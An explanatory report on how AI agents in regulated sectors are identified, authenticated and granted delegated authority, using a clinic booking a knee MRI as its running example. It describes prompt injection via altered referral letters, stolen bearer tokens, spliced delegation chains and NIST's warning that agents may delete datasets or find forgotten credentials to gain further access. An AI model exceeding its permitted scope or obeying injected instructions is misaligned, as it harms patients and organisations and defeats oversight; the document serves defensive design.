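# Identity for AI agents in regulated sectors: where existing frameworks fit and where they fail

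## What is an AI agent's identity, and what do regulated sectors need it to show?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses its own steps and acts through tools, accounts or other systems. Its identity is the information those systems use to recognise it, tell it apart from other callers and connect it to whoever is responsible for it. Banks, hospitals and cloud companies have given programs their own logins for decades, but the rules for those logins don't account for agents because they assume that the caller is either a person or a program that does much the same thing each time it runs.

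Part of the difference comes from how an agent receives instructions, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, an industry body that maintains login standards. A person who clicks a button or submits a form shows clearly what they want. An agent may have to work out what the person wants, and how much they have permitted, from a forwarded email thread, a scanned invoice and a spoken instruction. In medicine, insurance or law, someone has to be accountable for that interpretation.

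### A clinic's agent books a scan

A clinic might use an AI agent to book scans. A doctor types an instruction to get a patient a knee MRI this week. The agent opens the patient's record, finds the referral and sends a request to the booking system of an imaging centre, which is a separate company. The clinic, acting through the doctor, is the principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts. The imaging centre is the relying party, because it must decide whether to accept what the agent presents.

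Identification is the name the caller gives, such as "scan-booking agent, Northside Clinic". Anyone can give a name, so the centre also needs authentication, a check that the caller is what it claims to be. The agent presents a credential (a key, certificate or token) for this check. Authorization is the decision about what the authenticated caller may do. The centre might let this agent book an MRI but not read old images. The actions or data that a credential permits are its scope. Both companies then keep an audit record, a log of who did what, when and on whose authority.

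Authentication has two parts here, as South points out. The centre has to establish that the agent is the clinic's own software and that a real doctor meant to give it this particular permission. It may know for certain that Northside's agent is calling and still have no evidence that any doctor asked for the scan.

The doctor could skip all this by giving the agent their own password. This is called impersonation, because the agent acts with the doctor's credentials and the centre's log shows only the doctor. Under delegation, the agent has its own credential and proof of the limited authority the doctor gave it, and the log shows both the agent and the doctor. The two bookings look the same on the day, but the difference matters if the centre scanned the wrong knee and somebody has to find out months later whether the doctor or the agent chose it.

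### Four levels of identity

The phrase "the clinic's agent" is ambiguous. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates four levels of non-human identity and warns that confusing them leads to solutions that do not match the problem.

The lowest level is the trained model: its weights (the numbers that training produced), architecture and training history. The model stays the same until someone retrains it. It is a poor way to tell agents apart, since the clinic's booking agent and billing agent may run on the same model. Developers often publish a model card that describes the training data, intended use and test results, but the card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the model now running is the one it describes.

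The configured agent is the level above the model, and it is what the clinic's staff mean by "the booking agent". It consists of the clinic's standing instructions, the tools the agent may use and the credentials it holds. All of these can change while the model stays the same. Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related vulnerabilities at this level. An attacker can steal the agent's credentials or use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the agent will read, and a single altered referral letter might be enough.

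An agent can also be identified by its workload, which is one particular running program on one machine under one cloud account. The clinic's computers can start as many programs from the same configuration as the work requires. If a hospital group starts a new copy for each referral and shuts it down when the booking is complete, one agent can have thousands of copies running at once, each for a minute or two. The copies share a name, instructions and permissions, but each has read different documents, so a malicious letter may mislead one copy without affecting the others. Systems can tell the copies apart using short-lived workload credentials, which the infrastructure issues after checking the program that requests them. These credentials prove only that a trusted program is calling and do not guarantee what it will do next.

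The last level, delegated authority, covers what a person or organisation has allowed the software to do on their behalf. A model, an agent or a workload can carry this authority, usually as a signed token. The main rule is scope attenuation, which means that each further delegation may narrow the scope but never widen it. If the booking agent passes a job to a patient transport agent, the second agent may receive the time and address of the appointment, but must not gain access to records that the doctor never opened to the first. Otsuka and colleagues note that an agent has no legal personhood, so the chain of authority has to lead back to a person or organisation that has it.

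An inquiry into the wrong-knee error would need all four. If every copy of the agent makes the same mistake, the fault probably lies in the model or the configuration. If only one copy does, investigators will want to know what it had read. If the agent should never have been able to order scans, the fault is in the delegation.

### How agents get access now

Most organisations could not carry out that inquiry because they took shortcuts when connecting their agents. *Back to the Future*, a post by two staff members of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the common shortcuts, drawing on public comments NIST received for its project on agent identity.

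The simplest shortcut is for people to give an agent their personal or work password, but the systems it logs in to can then no longer distinguish the agent from the person. The problem is harder when the agent belongs to a customer. A clinic can set rules for its own software, but if a patient gives their portal password to a shopping-and-errands assistant, the clinic has little or no control over that agent and may not be able to distinguish it from the patient.

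Developers often give an agent a long-lived API key instead, a fixed string that a program sends with each request. Such a key does not prove identity, because anyone who obtains it can use it. The same is true of a bearer token, unless the system also requires proof of possession, which is evidence that the caller has the private key tied to the token. These strings can leak from many places, because agents carry them across networks and tools, and people leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

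Broad permissions make each of these problems worse. A person with more access than the job requires usually leaves the excess unused. An agent may try several routes to its goal, and NIST warns that along the way it may use unexpected data or tools, delete whole datasets, or find forgotten credentials and use them to gain further access. The local user account combines the problems. When a developer runs an agent on a laptop under their own login, the agent impersonates the developer and can do nearly anything the developer can.

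The largest recent survey to cover agent credentials comes from Postman, which makes tools for building the interfaces (APIs) through which programs call one another. Nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives responded. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that about a third of the companies give every agent its own identity, while three in ten let agents use the same credentials as any other program. About four in ten respondents had not worked out how agent credentials should work. Better-organised companies, which design their APIs before the software around them, were more likely to let agents share ordinary credentials (43.2%) than companies that do not work this way at all (23.0%). They also run many more agents, which may be the reason, though the survey shows only a correlation.

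A smaller survey of 202 enterprise IT and security leaders, conducted by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates with the security company Cequence, looks more reassuring, according to TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds*. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that 54.5% said they require and enforce a unique identity for each agent, while another 32.2% had the requirement on paper but did not enforce it consistently. The 54.5% figure may be overstated, because respondents seem to be describing their policy more than their practice. In the same survey, 94% were confident that their agents did not have too much access, yet only a third limited agents to the access their work required.

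The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) suggests that many organisations use several kinds of identity for their agents. In its survey of 228 IT and security professionals, 52% used workload identities, 43% used shared service accounts (logins created for software rather than a person) and 31% let agents operate under human identities. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, financed the survey and helped write the questions. The exact percentages in all this research deserve some caution, since the sponsors sell remedies for the problem they measure.

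Telemetry, which does not depend on what managers believe, supports the same conclusion. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) describes data from customers of Nudge Security, another vendor. Organisations with any agents had a median of seven. Employees had built many of them inside project trackers and sales databases, where an agent often runs with the access of whoever set it up. The agent's actions are then logged under that employee's name, which makes them hard to tell apart from the employee's own.

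### What regulated sectors add

An ordinary company can tolerate shortcuts like these until something breaks, but a regulated company has to be able to prove things to outsiders, even suspicious ones.

An agent's identity must first show who is accountable for the agent. Doctors, lawyers and many insurance adjusters work under a licence or admission that an authority can suspend. Software holds no such licence, so an agent's identity must be traceable to a person or unit that answers for it, its owner of record. In some tasks that owner must also hold the right licence. A valid credential that can be traced only to "the IT department" may satisfy the imaging centre's computers and still be useless to a medical board.

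Records must also be attributable, meaning that each action in the log is tied to a known agent and a known principal. The strictest form of attribution is non-repudiation, which requires evidence strong enough that a party cannot credibly deny an action. NIST names financial transactions and the sharing of health information as areas that depend on it. Non-repudiation is impossible when a doctor and an agent share credentials, because the doctor can always say the agent did it. In the Enterprise Management Associates survey, just over 46% of organisations could not easily produce a complete record of what a given agent had done over the previous 30 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*.

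Supervisors and auditors often also have a right of inspection, and they tend to use it long after the event. A copy of the booking agent that ran for forty seconds in March may matter to an inquiry two years later. The clinic would then need to show which configuration and model that copy used and who had authorised it, even though the credential had expired and the program had stopped.

Finally, the organisation has a duty to cut off access when an agent misbehaves or its authority ends. If the booking agent shares a key with the billing software and the appointment reminders, the clinic cannot shut out the agent without stopping the other two, so staff will hesitate when they need to act quickly.

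### Hosting an identity and enforcing its limits

These demands involve two jobs, hosting an agent's identity and enforcing it. An identity provider hosts the identity by registering the agent, recording its owner and issuing its credentials. Enforcing the identity means checking the agent's requests and limiting what it can do. In the scan example, the clinic's identity provider hosts the agent's identity, and the clinic's records system and the centre's booking system enforce it on each request.

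South recommends that systems holding data leave login and permission decisions to a dedicated authorization server or identity provider instead of writing their own logic. An administrator can then set policy in one place, though the records system must still apply the decisions. An organisation can identify its agents well but limit their access badly, or the reverse. The clinic might give its agent a unique, short-lived certificate and then let it read every patient's file. Or it might set strict limits on a key that five programs share, and never learn which one tried to exceed them.

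Organisations seem to be weaker at enforcing agents' permissions than at identifying agents. In the Enterprise Management Associates survey, as SecureWorld reports, 54.5% of organisations claimed to enforce unique identities, but only 34.2% evaluated an agent's authorization when it tried to act. The rest relied on permissions granted earlier.

Specialists disagree about how much of the remedy already exists. NIST regards these as old problems, and holds that organisations can already issue narrow, short-lived credentials with established standards. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can derive identity for agents by extending systems designed for humans, but their review of the standards is milder. They rate authentication as the most mature function and find that authorization works for simple delegation, but not for chains of several agents. South similarly argues that existing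 standards work well inside one organisation's systems while the agent works in step with its user, but may fall short when the agent crosses into another organisation or continues without the user. By that measure, existing standards suit the clinic's agent when it opens the clinic's own records, but may fall short when it calls the imaging centre.

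## How can a system verify which agent is calling?

When Northside's booking agent sends a request, the imaging centre's server receives data from some machine on the internet. To confirm that the data came from Northside, the server needs something that only Northside's agent could have sent. Engineers have worked on this problem for ordinary software for decades. Most of their methods also work for agents, and the methods differ mainly in what an impostor would have to steal.

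### API keys and certificates

An API key is easy to steal because the agent sends the key itself with every request, which exposes it to every proxy and log along the way. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) rejects static API keys for agents. It adds that such keys are hard to replace, since every program that uses the old key needs the new one. The paper is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, and was written by people at AWS, OpenAI, Okta and three other companies.

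An agent that identifies itself with a certificate never sends its secret over the network. The agent has a private key and a matching public key. An X.509 certificate, the kind a browser checks when it opens a bank's website, links the public key to a name, and a certificate authority signs it. On most websites only the server presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS both sides do. As they set up the encrypted connection, the agent signs part of the exchange with its private key and the centre checks the signature. The exchange differs every time, so a thief can't reuse a recording of an earlier one.

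Mutual TLS authenticates a connection, though, and the connection may end before the request reaches its destination. Many companies put their servers behind a gateway or load balancer that decrypts the traffic and opens a new connection to the server, so the booking system receives the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's. Mutual TLS also requires a private key on the agent's machine, and no administrator can install keys by hand for thousands of copies that each run for a minute.

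### SPIFFE and SPIRE

SPIFFE (the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard that removes the manual step. It defines how to name a running program and what its credentials look like. SPIRE is software that issues those credentials.

An administrator at Northside first registers the agent by pairing a name with a description of the program that may use it. The description might cover any process that runs in the scheduling part of the clinic's systems, under the service account "scan-booker", from one particular container image (a packaged copy of a program and the files it needs).

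SPIRE then checks whether a process fits the description, using an inspection called attestation instead of a password. A helper program runs on each machine (SPIRE's documentation also calls it an agent, though it contains no AI) and proves to a central server which machine it is on, often with a document signed by the cloud provider. When the booking agent starts and requests an identity, the helper uses the operating system to identify the process making the request, and the container platform to find which image and account that process uses.

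If the answers match the entry, the helper gives the process a private key it created for that entry and a certificate signed by the server. The certificate lasts an hour by default, and SPIRE replaces it before it expires. Kasselman and colleagues want each renewal to serve as a new check, so that a program whose condition has worsened might not get its next credential.

The name in the certificate might be `spiffe://northside.example/scheduling/scan-booking`. The first part, `northside.example`, is the trust domain, the organisation or system that vouches for the name. The rest is a path that Northside chose, and its words have no fixed meaning outside the clinic. The name does not include the model, the version of the agent's instructions, the doctor, the permitted actions or the owner of record. Copies of the agent usually share a name because all processes that match the same entry receive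 the same one, and those on the same machine normally share a key and certificate too. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that engineers at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco were still discussing how loosely existing standards distinguish a piece of software from one running instance of it.

The imaging centre can check Northside's certificates only if it already has the public keys of Northside's trust domain. Companies mostly arrange this privately. According to IETF notes, two engineers at a July 2026 meeting proposed a standard way to look up the keys, but the working group had not yet added it to its agreed programme.

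### What happens when someone steals a token

A company that adopts SPIFFE may still be vulnerable to credential theft. Kasselman and colleagues note that one of SPIFFE's three credential formats, the JWT-SVID, is a bearer token, which anyone who holds it can use.

Suppose the clinic's gateway writes whole requests into a debugging log, and a contractor copies the booking agent's token from it. If it is a bearer token, the contractor can use it from a laptop at home. The centre checks the issuer's signature and the expiry time. Both are valid, so it lets the contractor see or change appointments until the token expires.

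The IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) has designed a pair of tokens to prevent this. The first names the agent and contains its public key. The second is a proof that the agent signs afresh for each request. Campbell and Schwenkschuster (2026), in *WIMSE Workload Proof Token*, specify what goes into the proof:

- the address that the request is going to
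- an expiry time, minutes or seconds away
- a unique number
- a hash of the identity token, meaning a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the token
- a hash of any access token sent with the request.

The contractor now has both tokens from the log but not the private key. If they sign a new proof with their own key, the signature does not match the public key in the identity token. If they send the old proof to a different address, the address does not match. If they combine it with another person's access token, the hash does not match. They can still repeat the request to the same address before the proof expires, unless the centre records the unique numbers it has already seen. Campbell and Schwenkschuster recommend keeping this record but do not require it.

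The required fields also leave out the body of the request. Someone who controlled a proxy between the clinic and the centre could, in principle, keep the proof and change "left knee" to "right knee". WIMSE has an alternative that would suit a medical order better, in which the agent signs the request itself, including a digest of its content.

DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) applies the same idea to OAuth, the most common standard for giving software limited access to someone's account. The software creates a key pair, the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the access token, and the software signs a short proof for each request. The contractor would fail here too. But the software can generate its own DPoP key, so the proof shows only that the caller has the key tied to the token, not which program the caller is. A WIMSE proof uses a key that an identity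 system has already linked to a name.

Neither method helps much once an intruder controls the agent's machine. A security chip can stop the intruder from copying the key, but they can still use the chip to sign requests while they are inside. A changeover period is also risky, because a thief can use a stolen bearer token while the server accepts both old and new tokens. Campbell and Schwenkschuster suggest that the server refuse bearer tokens from any caller known to support the new tokens.

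### The IETF's work on agents

The WIMSE documents were still drafts in July 2026. According to the IETF notes, the credential format was in its last round of comments within the working group, with only details left to settle. The proof token had made little progress since the previous meeting, and the hope was to finish it by the San Francisco meeting in November.

The group's main document specifically about agents is AIMS (Agent Identity Management System), by Kasselman and colleagues. AIMS arranges existing standards in layers and is not a product or a new protocol. Identifiers and credentials are at the bottom, followed by authentication and authorization, with monitoring and policy above them. Every agent gets exactly one identifier, which can be a SPIFFE name. Kasselman and colleagues told the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), a meeting in June, that AI is software and that people were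 too quick to invent new "AI" protocols.

The draft has given little detail on security. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in the spring, its security section was still marked "TODO". The July version has two short paragraphs, which refer readers to the security advice for the standards that AIMS combines and do not discuss any threat particular to agents. The most useful rule on such threats is in the part about issuing credentials, which forbids giving the language model access to any credential, so that nobody can trick it into revealing one. The WIMSE group has since adopted the draft, as its status page shows (Kasselman and colleagues), and a new version under the group's name has replaced it. Adoption makes it official work of the group but not a standard.

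Some participants at the July meeting criticized the draft's premise that an agent is a workload. One opposed adopting the draft for now because he thought it conflated definitions. Another doubted that every agent is a workload, and asked whether a caller with only a client ID and a secret would count as one. The question matters in practice for agents that employees build inside project trackers and sales databases. The software vendor generally runs those agents on its own machines, so the employer has no process for SPIRE to inspect and must rely on whatever identity the vendor provides.

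### Checking the program does not check the model

Even where SPIRE can inspect the process, the inspection may reveal little about the agent. The approved container image might contain only the code that passes messages between the model and the tools. The model's name may be in a settings file, and the agent may load its instructions from a database when it starts. If somebody changed both, the process would still match its registration entry and receive the same certificate.

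Under AIMS, an identity system may examine the software, its configuration and the machine before issuing a credential, but Kasselman and colleagues do not require any particular check. Their minimum audit record includes the agent's identifier, the user it acted for, the tool, the action, the decision and the time, along with any risk assessment that influenced the decision. It has no field for the model or the version of the instructions, so an inspector might be unable to tell two years later which ones the booking agent was using in March.

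Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, propose putting the agent's configuration into its credential. The clinic's certificate authority would write the approved model, the list of tools and a hash of the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) into the agent's identity token. With each request, the agent's host would send a signed report of what the agent is running now, and the imaging centre would compare the report with the token. If someone at the clinic swapped the model, the centre would refuse the request, even though the agent's key and certificate had not changed.

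Nguyen and Husain tested a version of these checks in a simulated federation of organisations, with 75 trials for most attacks. The checks raised the share of swapped models that the system stopped from 0% to 100%, and the share of altered system prompts from 27% to 100%. Without the checks, the system never stopped a swapped model because the replacement did the job.

These perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. The whole simulation ran in one process, where the checking code could read the agent's settings directly, so the experiment mostly confirms that a program can compare two values. It also tested an organisation checking its own agents, not another organisation's. In the software package that Nguyen and Husain released, which they did not use for these results, the caller's own host supplies the report, and they acknowledge that a compromised host could falsify it.

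Hardware attestation is meant to guard against a dishonest host. A security chip, or a protected area of the processor, measures software as it loads and signs the result with a key that the machine's operator cannot extract. The system being called can then trace the signature to the chip's manufacturer. How much this proves depends on who runs the model, and many agents use a model that a vendor runs behind an API.

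| Evidence the agent presents | If the clinic runs the model | If a vendor runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the system prompt and tools | The host reports that it is using the approved text and code | The same, but nothing about instructions the vendor may add |
| Identity of the model | The host can hash the file of weights | The host can report only the name it asked for and the name the vendor returned |
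| Hardware attestation of the agent's machine | The approved program loaded, and the approved weights if the system measures them | The approved program loaded on the clinic's machine, with no evidence about the vendor's servers |
| Hardware attestation of the vendor's servers | Not needed | Which software and weights the servers loaded, if the vendor supplies the evidence and links it to this request |

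A model name is particularly weak evidence, because a vendor can change the model behind a name without the clinic changing anything. The clinic can't produce evidence on its own about what the vendor's servers are running. Even if the vendor supplied a hash of the weights, the imaging centre would need to know which tested model that hash belonged to. A hash of the system prompt is more practical, since the clinic controls the text. But many prompts include the date or the user's name, so the clinic would have to hash a template and trust the host to fill it in honestly.

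A compromised machine might also obtain a genuine attestation report from a healthy one and present it as its own. At the IETF's July meeting, two engineers proposed carrying attestation evidence in the headers of each request so that it would pass through proxies intact. One participant objected that the evidence had to be tied to the session and pointed to a known vulnerability of this kind. A presenter answered that each request would contain a unique value, but another participant warned that tying a platform to a key is very complex. The meeting notes record no resolution.

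### Agent cards

An agent can also describe itself by publishing an agent card, a file with its name, provider, web address, skills and accepted login methods. Agent cards are part of Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google introduced for communication between agents. Northside's booking agent might read the cards of several transport companies' agents to find one that offers wheelchair-accessible taxis for a patient.

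The provider can sign the card. Otsuka and colleagues find that the signature protects the card's integrity and that A2A leaves identity and authorization to other protocols. If the clinic already knows that the signing key belongs to Citywide Transport, it can confirm that Citywide signed the card and that nobody has changed it since. Otherwise, the signature shows only that one unknown party wrote the whole card.

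The signature doesn't make the contents true in either case. Citywide can sign a card advertising wheelchair access and careful handling of medical data even if its agent provides neither. The company can also replace the model behind the agent without changing the card. A statement from an independent body that had tested the agent would be better evidence, though it would cover only the version tested. Cards also do little for the imaging centre, because they mainly help callers find an agent. When an agent calls the centre, it still has to prove that it has a private key belonging to the named agent.

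### A verified agent can still do the wrong thing

The booking agent may have the right key, the approved model and an unaltered prompt, and still book the wrong scan. The same model can give different answers to the same input, and malicious instructions in a referral letter can redirect an agent without changing anything that a certificate or hash covers.

In Nguyen and Husain's experiment, for example, the system stopped 51% of prompt-injection attacks without the added checks and 52% with all of them, including rules on what agents could write to databases. The agents ran on small or older models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and the rate ranged from 0% on two models to 93% on another, so the average is a poor guide to current systems. But there is no reason to expect identity checks to work better with a newer model, because the attack does not involve a false identity.

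Limiting what an authenticated agent can do is more promising. In *Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth (editor's copy)*, a comment on the AIMS draft, Bu (2026) favours separating the component that uses the credentials from the planner, the part of the agent that decides what to do in natural language. The clinic could build a small conventional program that holds the key and sends a booking only if the patient has an open referral for that part of the body. A malicious letter might still confuse the planner, but the program would not book a scan that no doctor had ordered.

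Flanagan argues that knowing which software is making a request reveals very little about whether to allow it. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) makes the same argument about the identity layer emerging for agents on the web. Flanagan adds that a service can sometimes confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it. That may be enough for a hotel, but an imaging centre usually needs to know which clinician ordered the scan.

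Stronger identification can also reduce the privacy of people who use agents. Flanagan warns that if a patient's assistant presents the same identifier to a clinic, a pharmacy and a job site, those services could link the visits and work out what the patient was trying to do. AIMS requires a single stable identifier for each agent to help auditors trace actions across systems, but that identifier would also make it easier to track a patient.

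## How can an agent prove whose authority it acts under?

Northside's booking agent can use its key to prove that it belongs to the clinic. To prove that a doctor sent it, the agent needs a statement from a party the other side already trusts. In most systems this statement is an OAuth access token issued by an authorization server.

### From consent to access token

Suppose a doctor wants the booking agent to read referrals and request scans. The agent, which OAuth 2.0 calls the client, sends the doctor's browser to the clinic's authorization server with its ID and a list of the scopes it wants. The doctor logs in there, so the agent never handles the password. The server then shows the doctor a page describing the request. If the doctor approves, the server sends the browser back to the agent with a one-time code. The agent sends this code directly to the server, with proof that it began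 the request, and receives an access token.

The agent sends this token to the records system with each request. The system checks who signed the token, whether it has expired, whether the server issued it for this system and whether its scope covers the request.

OpenID Connect, a layer on top of OAuth, adds a second token that shows the client who logged in and when. This ID token is evidence of a login and doesn't permit the agent to do anything.

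An access token typically identifies both the doctor and the client, so OAuth works well when one agent calls one system, but less well when agents pass jobs to each other. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, point out that a token's contents are fixed once the server issues it, while an agent may come up with actions nobody listed in advance. OAuth also assumes that each client acts for one user at a time. An agent in a clinic's group chat might take instructions from a doctor and a receptionist who have different permissions, and South found no popular protocol for agents that several people share.

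### Passing the job to a second agent

Before the scan, the patient's insurer may have to agree to pay for it, a step called prior authorization. The booking agent asks a second agent, the document agent, to collect the notes and send the request. The booking agent could hand over its own token, but then the document agent could book scans too, and the log would show the booking agent reading the notes instead of the document agent.

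Token exchange, which the IETF published as RFC 8693 in 2020, avoids this. The booking agent sends the authorization server its own token, which represents the doctor's authority, and another that identifies the document agent. It also asks for a narrower scope. If the clinic's policy allows the exchange, the server issues a new token. In simplified form it might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "login.northside.example",
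  "aud": "api.northside.example",
  "sub": "doctor-4471",
  "act": {
    "sub": "document-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "booking-agent" }
  },
  "scope": "knee-notes.read prior-auth.request",
  "exp": "15:00"
}
```

The subject (`sub`) is the person whose authority the token carries, and the actor (`act`) is the software using it. The inner `act` identifies the agent that had the job before. The other fields specify the issuer, the system that should accept the token, the scope and the expiry time.

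RFC 8693 also allows the server to leave out the actor, and the result is impersonation. The clinic's audit record then looks quite different:

| | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Identities in the token | doctor-4471 | doctor-4471, with document-agent as actor |
| Entry in the log | 14:02, doctor-4471 opened the knee notes | 14:02, document-agent opened the knee notes for doctor-4471 |
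| If the notes reach the wrong company | The log can't show whether the doctor or an agent sent them | The log shows which agent sent them and whose authority it used |

Some AI agents in regulated work already impersonate human users. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) describes insurers whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters, and private equity firms that have let AI assistants read email and deal documents using partners' credentials. The accounts come from working group members and include no names or counts, so they don't show how common the practice is.

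Delegation makes a better record, but the doctor doesn't sign it. The authorization server writes both the subject and the actor. The record shows that the server had accepted the doctor's login and consent at some point and that its policy allowed the exchange, but not that the doctor wanted these particular notes to leave the clinic.

### Three hops to the insurer

The doctor's authority now passes through two agents before it reaches a third, which belongs to the insurer. Each hop has its own scope and expiry time:

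| Hop | From and to | Scope | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doctor to booking agent | Read referrals and knee notes, book scans, request prior authorization | 17:00 |
| 2 | Booking agent to document agent | Read knee notes, request prior authorization | 15:00 |
| 3 | Document agent to insurer's agent | Request prior authorization for one left-knee MRI | 14:30 |

If S(n) is the scope at hop n, scope attenuation requires that

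S(n+1) ⊆ S(n) and expiry(n+1) ≤ expiry(n).

The first part is the familiar rule that delegation can't widen scope. The second adds that no permission may outlast the one it came from. Northside's authorization server can enforce this at the second hop because it issued the first token and can compare the second token with it.

The insurer can't make that comparison. It receives the third scope and the 14:30 expiry, but it would need the second row of the table to check the third, and the first row to check the second. The nested actor claims list the earlier agents but don't supply those rows, and RFC 8693 leaves expiry times out of actor claims. If the doctor's permission had ended at noon and a misconfigured server had issued the last token anyway, the token would still look valid to the insurer.

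The two companies may describe permissions in different terms. The insurer will probably issue its own token for its own systems, with a scope called something like `pa.submit`. No program can determine whether that scope is narrower than Northside's `prior-auth.request` unless the companies have agreed on a translation, because the answer depends on what each company means by its label.

The insurer also can't base its decision on the earlier agents. RFC 8693 requires systems to consider only a token's top-level claims and its current actor when deciding on access. *chain splicing writeup*, a mailing-list post about the standard, quotes the rule: "Prior actors identified by any nested act claims are informational only." So even if the insurer learned that someone had hijacked Northside's booking agent, the standard wouldn't allow it to refuse every token with that agent in its history.

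The restriction is justified because, as the same post points out, the standard does not require a signature on each step, so anyone relying on the history must trust the server that issued the last token for all of it. The standard also does not require proof that the two input tokens in an exchange came from the same job. Someone with a token from the knee case and another from a different patient's case might be able to combine them into a chain of delegation that never took place.

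In practice the insurer may get less than this. According to the OpenID Foundation, the last service in a four-hop chain may be able to identify only the agent that called it, not the person who started the job or the agents in between.

Even perfect attenuation would leave some gaps. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, separates permission to read a document from permission to send it to someone else. Northside would therefore need separate permissions for "read knee notes" and "disclose knee notes to this insurer". Many permitted actions can also add up to something nobody approved. For example, a hundred valid requests could together reveal most of a patient's history. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, names limits on such accumulation as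 one of the two main unsolved problems, along with enforcement while an agent is running.

### Published standards that could help

Rich authorization requests, an OAuth extension that the IETF published in 2023 as RFC 9396, replace short scope labels with structured descriptions. Instead of `prior-auth.request`, the booking agent could ask for permission to submit one request to one insurer for an MRI of one patient's left knee. The doctor would see those details on the consent page, and the insurer could compare them with the request it receives. But the standard defines only the overall format, so Northside and the insurer would still have to agree on fields for the patient, the procedure and the side of the body.

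Consent pages also work only if the doctor is at a browser, but prior authorization can take days, and the insurer might ask for an older X-ray long after the original token expired. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a finished OpenID Foundation standard, lets the agent ask the authorization server to contact the doctor on another device. The doctor reads a short message on their phone, and the agent gets a new token only if they approve. This gives the clinic fresh evidence of consent for the extra disclosure, though a doctor who receives forty messages a day may stop reading them.

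Verifiable credentials, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, come closer to what the insurer needs. A verifiable credential is a digitally signed statement that its holder can show to any party that trusts the issuer. Northside could issue one stating that doctor 4471 has authorised the booking agent to seek approval for this scan. The booking agent could then sign a narrower credential for the document agent. The document agent would present both credentials to the insurer and prove that it holds the key named in the narrower one. The insurer could then compare the scopes and expiry times without calling Northside's authorization server.

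This works only if both companies use the same vocabulary for permissions and the insurer has a reason to trust Northside as an issuer. As with a signed agent card, the signature doesn't prove that the statement is true. Northside might never have checked that doctor 4471 has a licence. Showing the whole chain also reveals how the clinic organises its work, including the names of agents the insurer doesn't need to know about.

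### Drafts and prototypes

Several drafts would extend token exchange. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), by engineers from Oracle, JPMorgan Chase and two other companies, defines six ways to preserve a delegation chain. They differ in how much of the chain the recipient sees and whether the recipient can verify it or must trust the issuing server. An insurer would want a verifiable chain, while a clinic might prefer to show only the current actor.

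*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a single format for describing the actor in different kinds of OAuth token and marking whether it is a person or an AI agent. OAuth systems have no consistent way to do either. The draft is an individual proposal, which any engineer can submit to the IETF, and is not a standard.

Transaction tokens, defined in another draft, are short-lived signed records that a company creates when a request enters its systems. Each internal service passes the record along, which preserves the doctor's identity and the purpose of the request. This would suit Northside's own systems, but the design covers only a single trust domain, so it doesn't extend to the insurer.

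Identity assertion grants, also a draft, do work across applications. The clinic's identity provider signs a statement about the doctor, and another application's authorization server accepts it and issues its own token without a second consent page. The method best suits applications that already rely on the same identity provider, such as the clinic's records and scheduling software. The insurer would have to decide to trust Northside's provider, which is mostly a contractual question.

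Ibrahim and Li drop the idea that a token should carry all the authority. Their prototype keeps delegations in a graph of relationships, which the system consults on every request. One link might show that the doctor may view the knee notes, another that the doctor has delegated to the booking agent, and a third that the booking agent has delegated to the document agent. Each link can have a condition, such as "expires in 10 seconds". The system allows a request only if three things are true at that moment:

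- the clinic's existing policy would let the doctor do it
- an unbroken path of valid delegations leads from the doctor to the agent
- the record falls within the scope of the delegation.

If the doctor loses access to a patient's file, the agents lose it at the next check, even if nobody has changed their tokens. Ibrahim and Li prove that their additions leave existing permissions unchanged and that no agent gets access without a valid delegation. They also measure how much the extra checks slow down large synthetic permission systems. The proofs assume that the graph is correct, and the benchmark measures only speed, so neither shows whether a real hospital could keep such a graph accurate. The insurer would also need either access to Northside's graph or an answer from Northside that it trusts.

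A signed mandate limits an agent's authority to one exact action. *Provable Authority*, a design paper by Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) at the identity company ChainIT, applies this idea to payments. The system computes a digest of the payer, payee, amount and other details, and a person or policy approves that digest. The agent then receives a single-use credential for that transaction only. If anyone changes the payee's account, the digest no longer matches and the payment fails.

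A prior authorization request could work the same way, with the patient, procedure and knee included in the digest. That would fix a weakness of ordinary approvals, in which the computer may later send something different from what the person approved on screen. Blackburn and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a scenario but report no test of it, and they sell the platform it describes.

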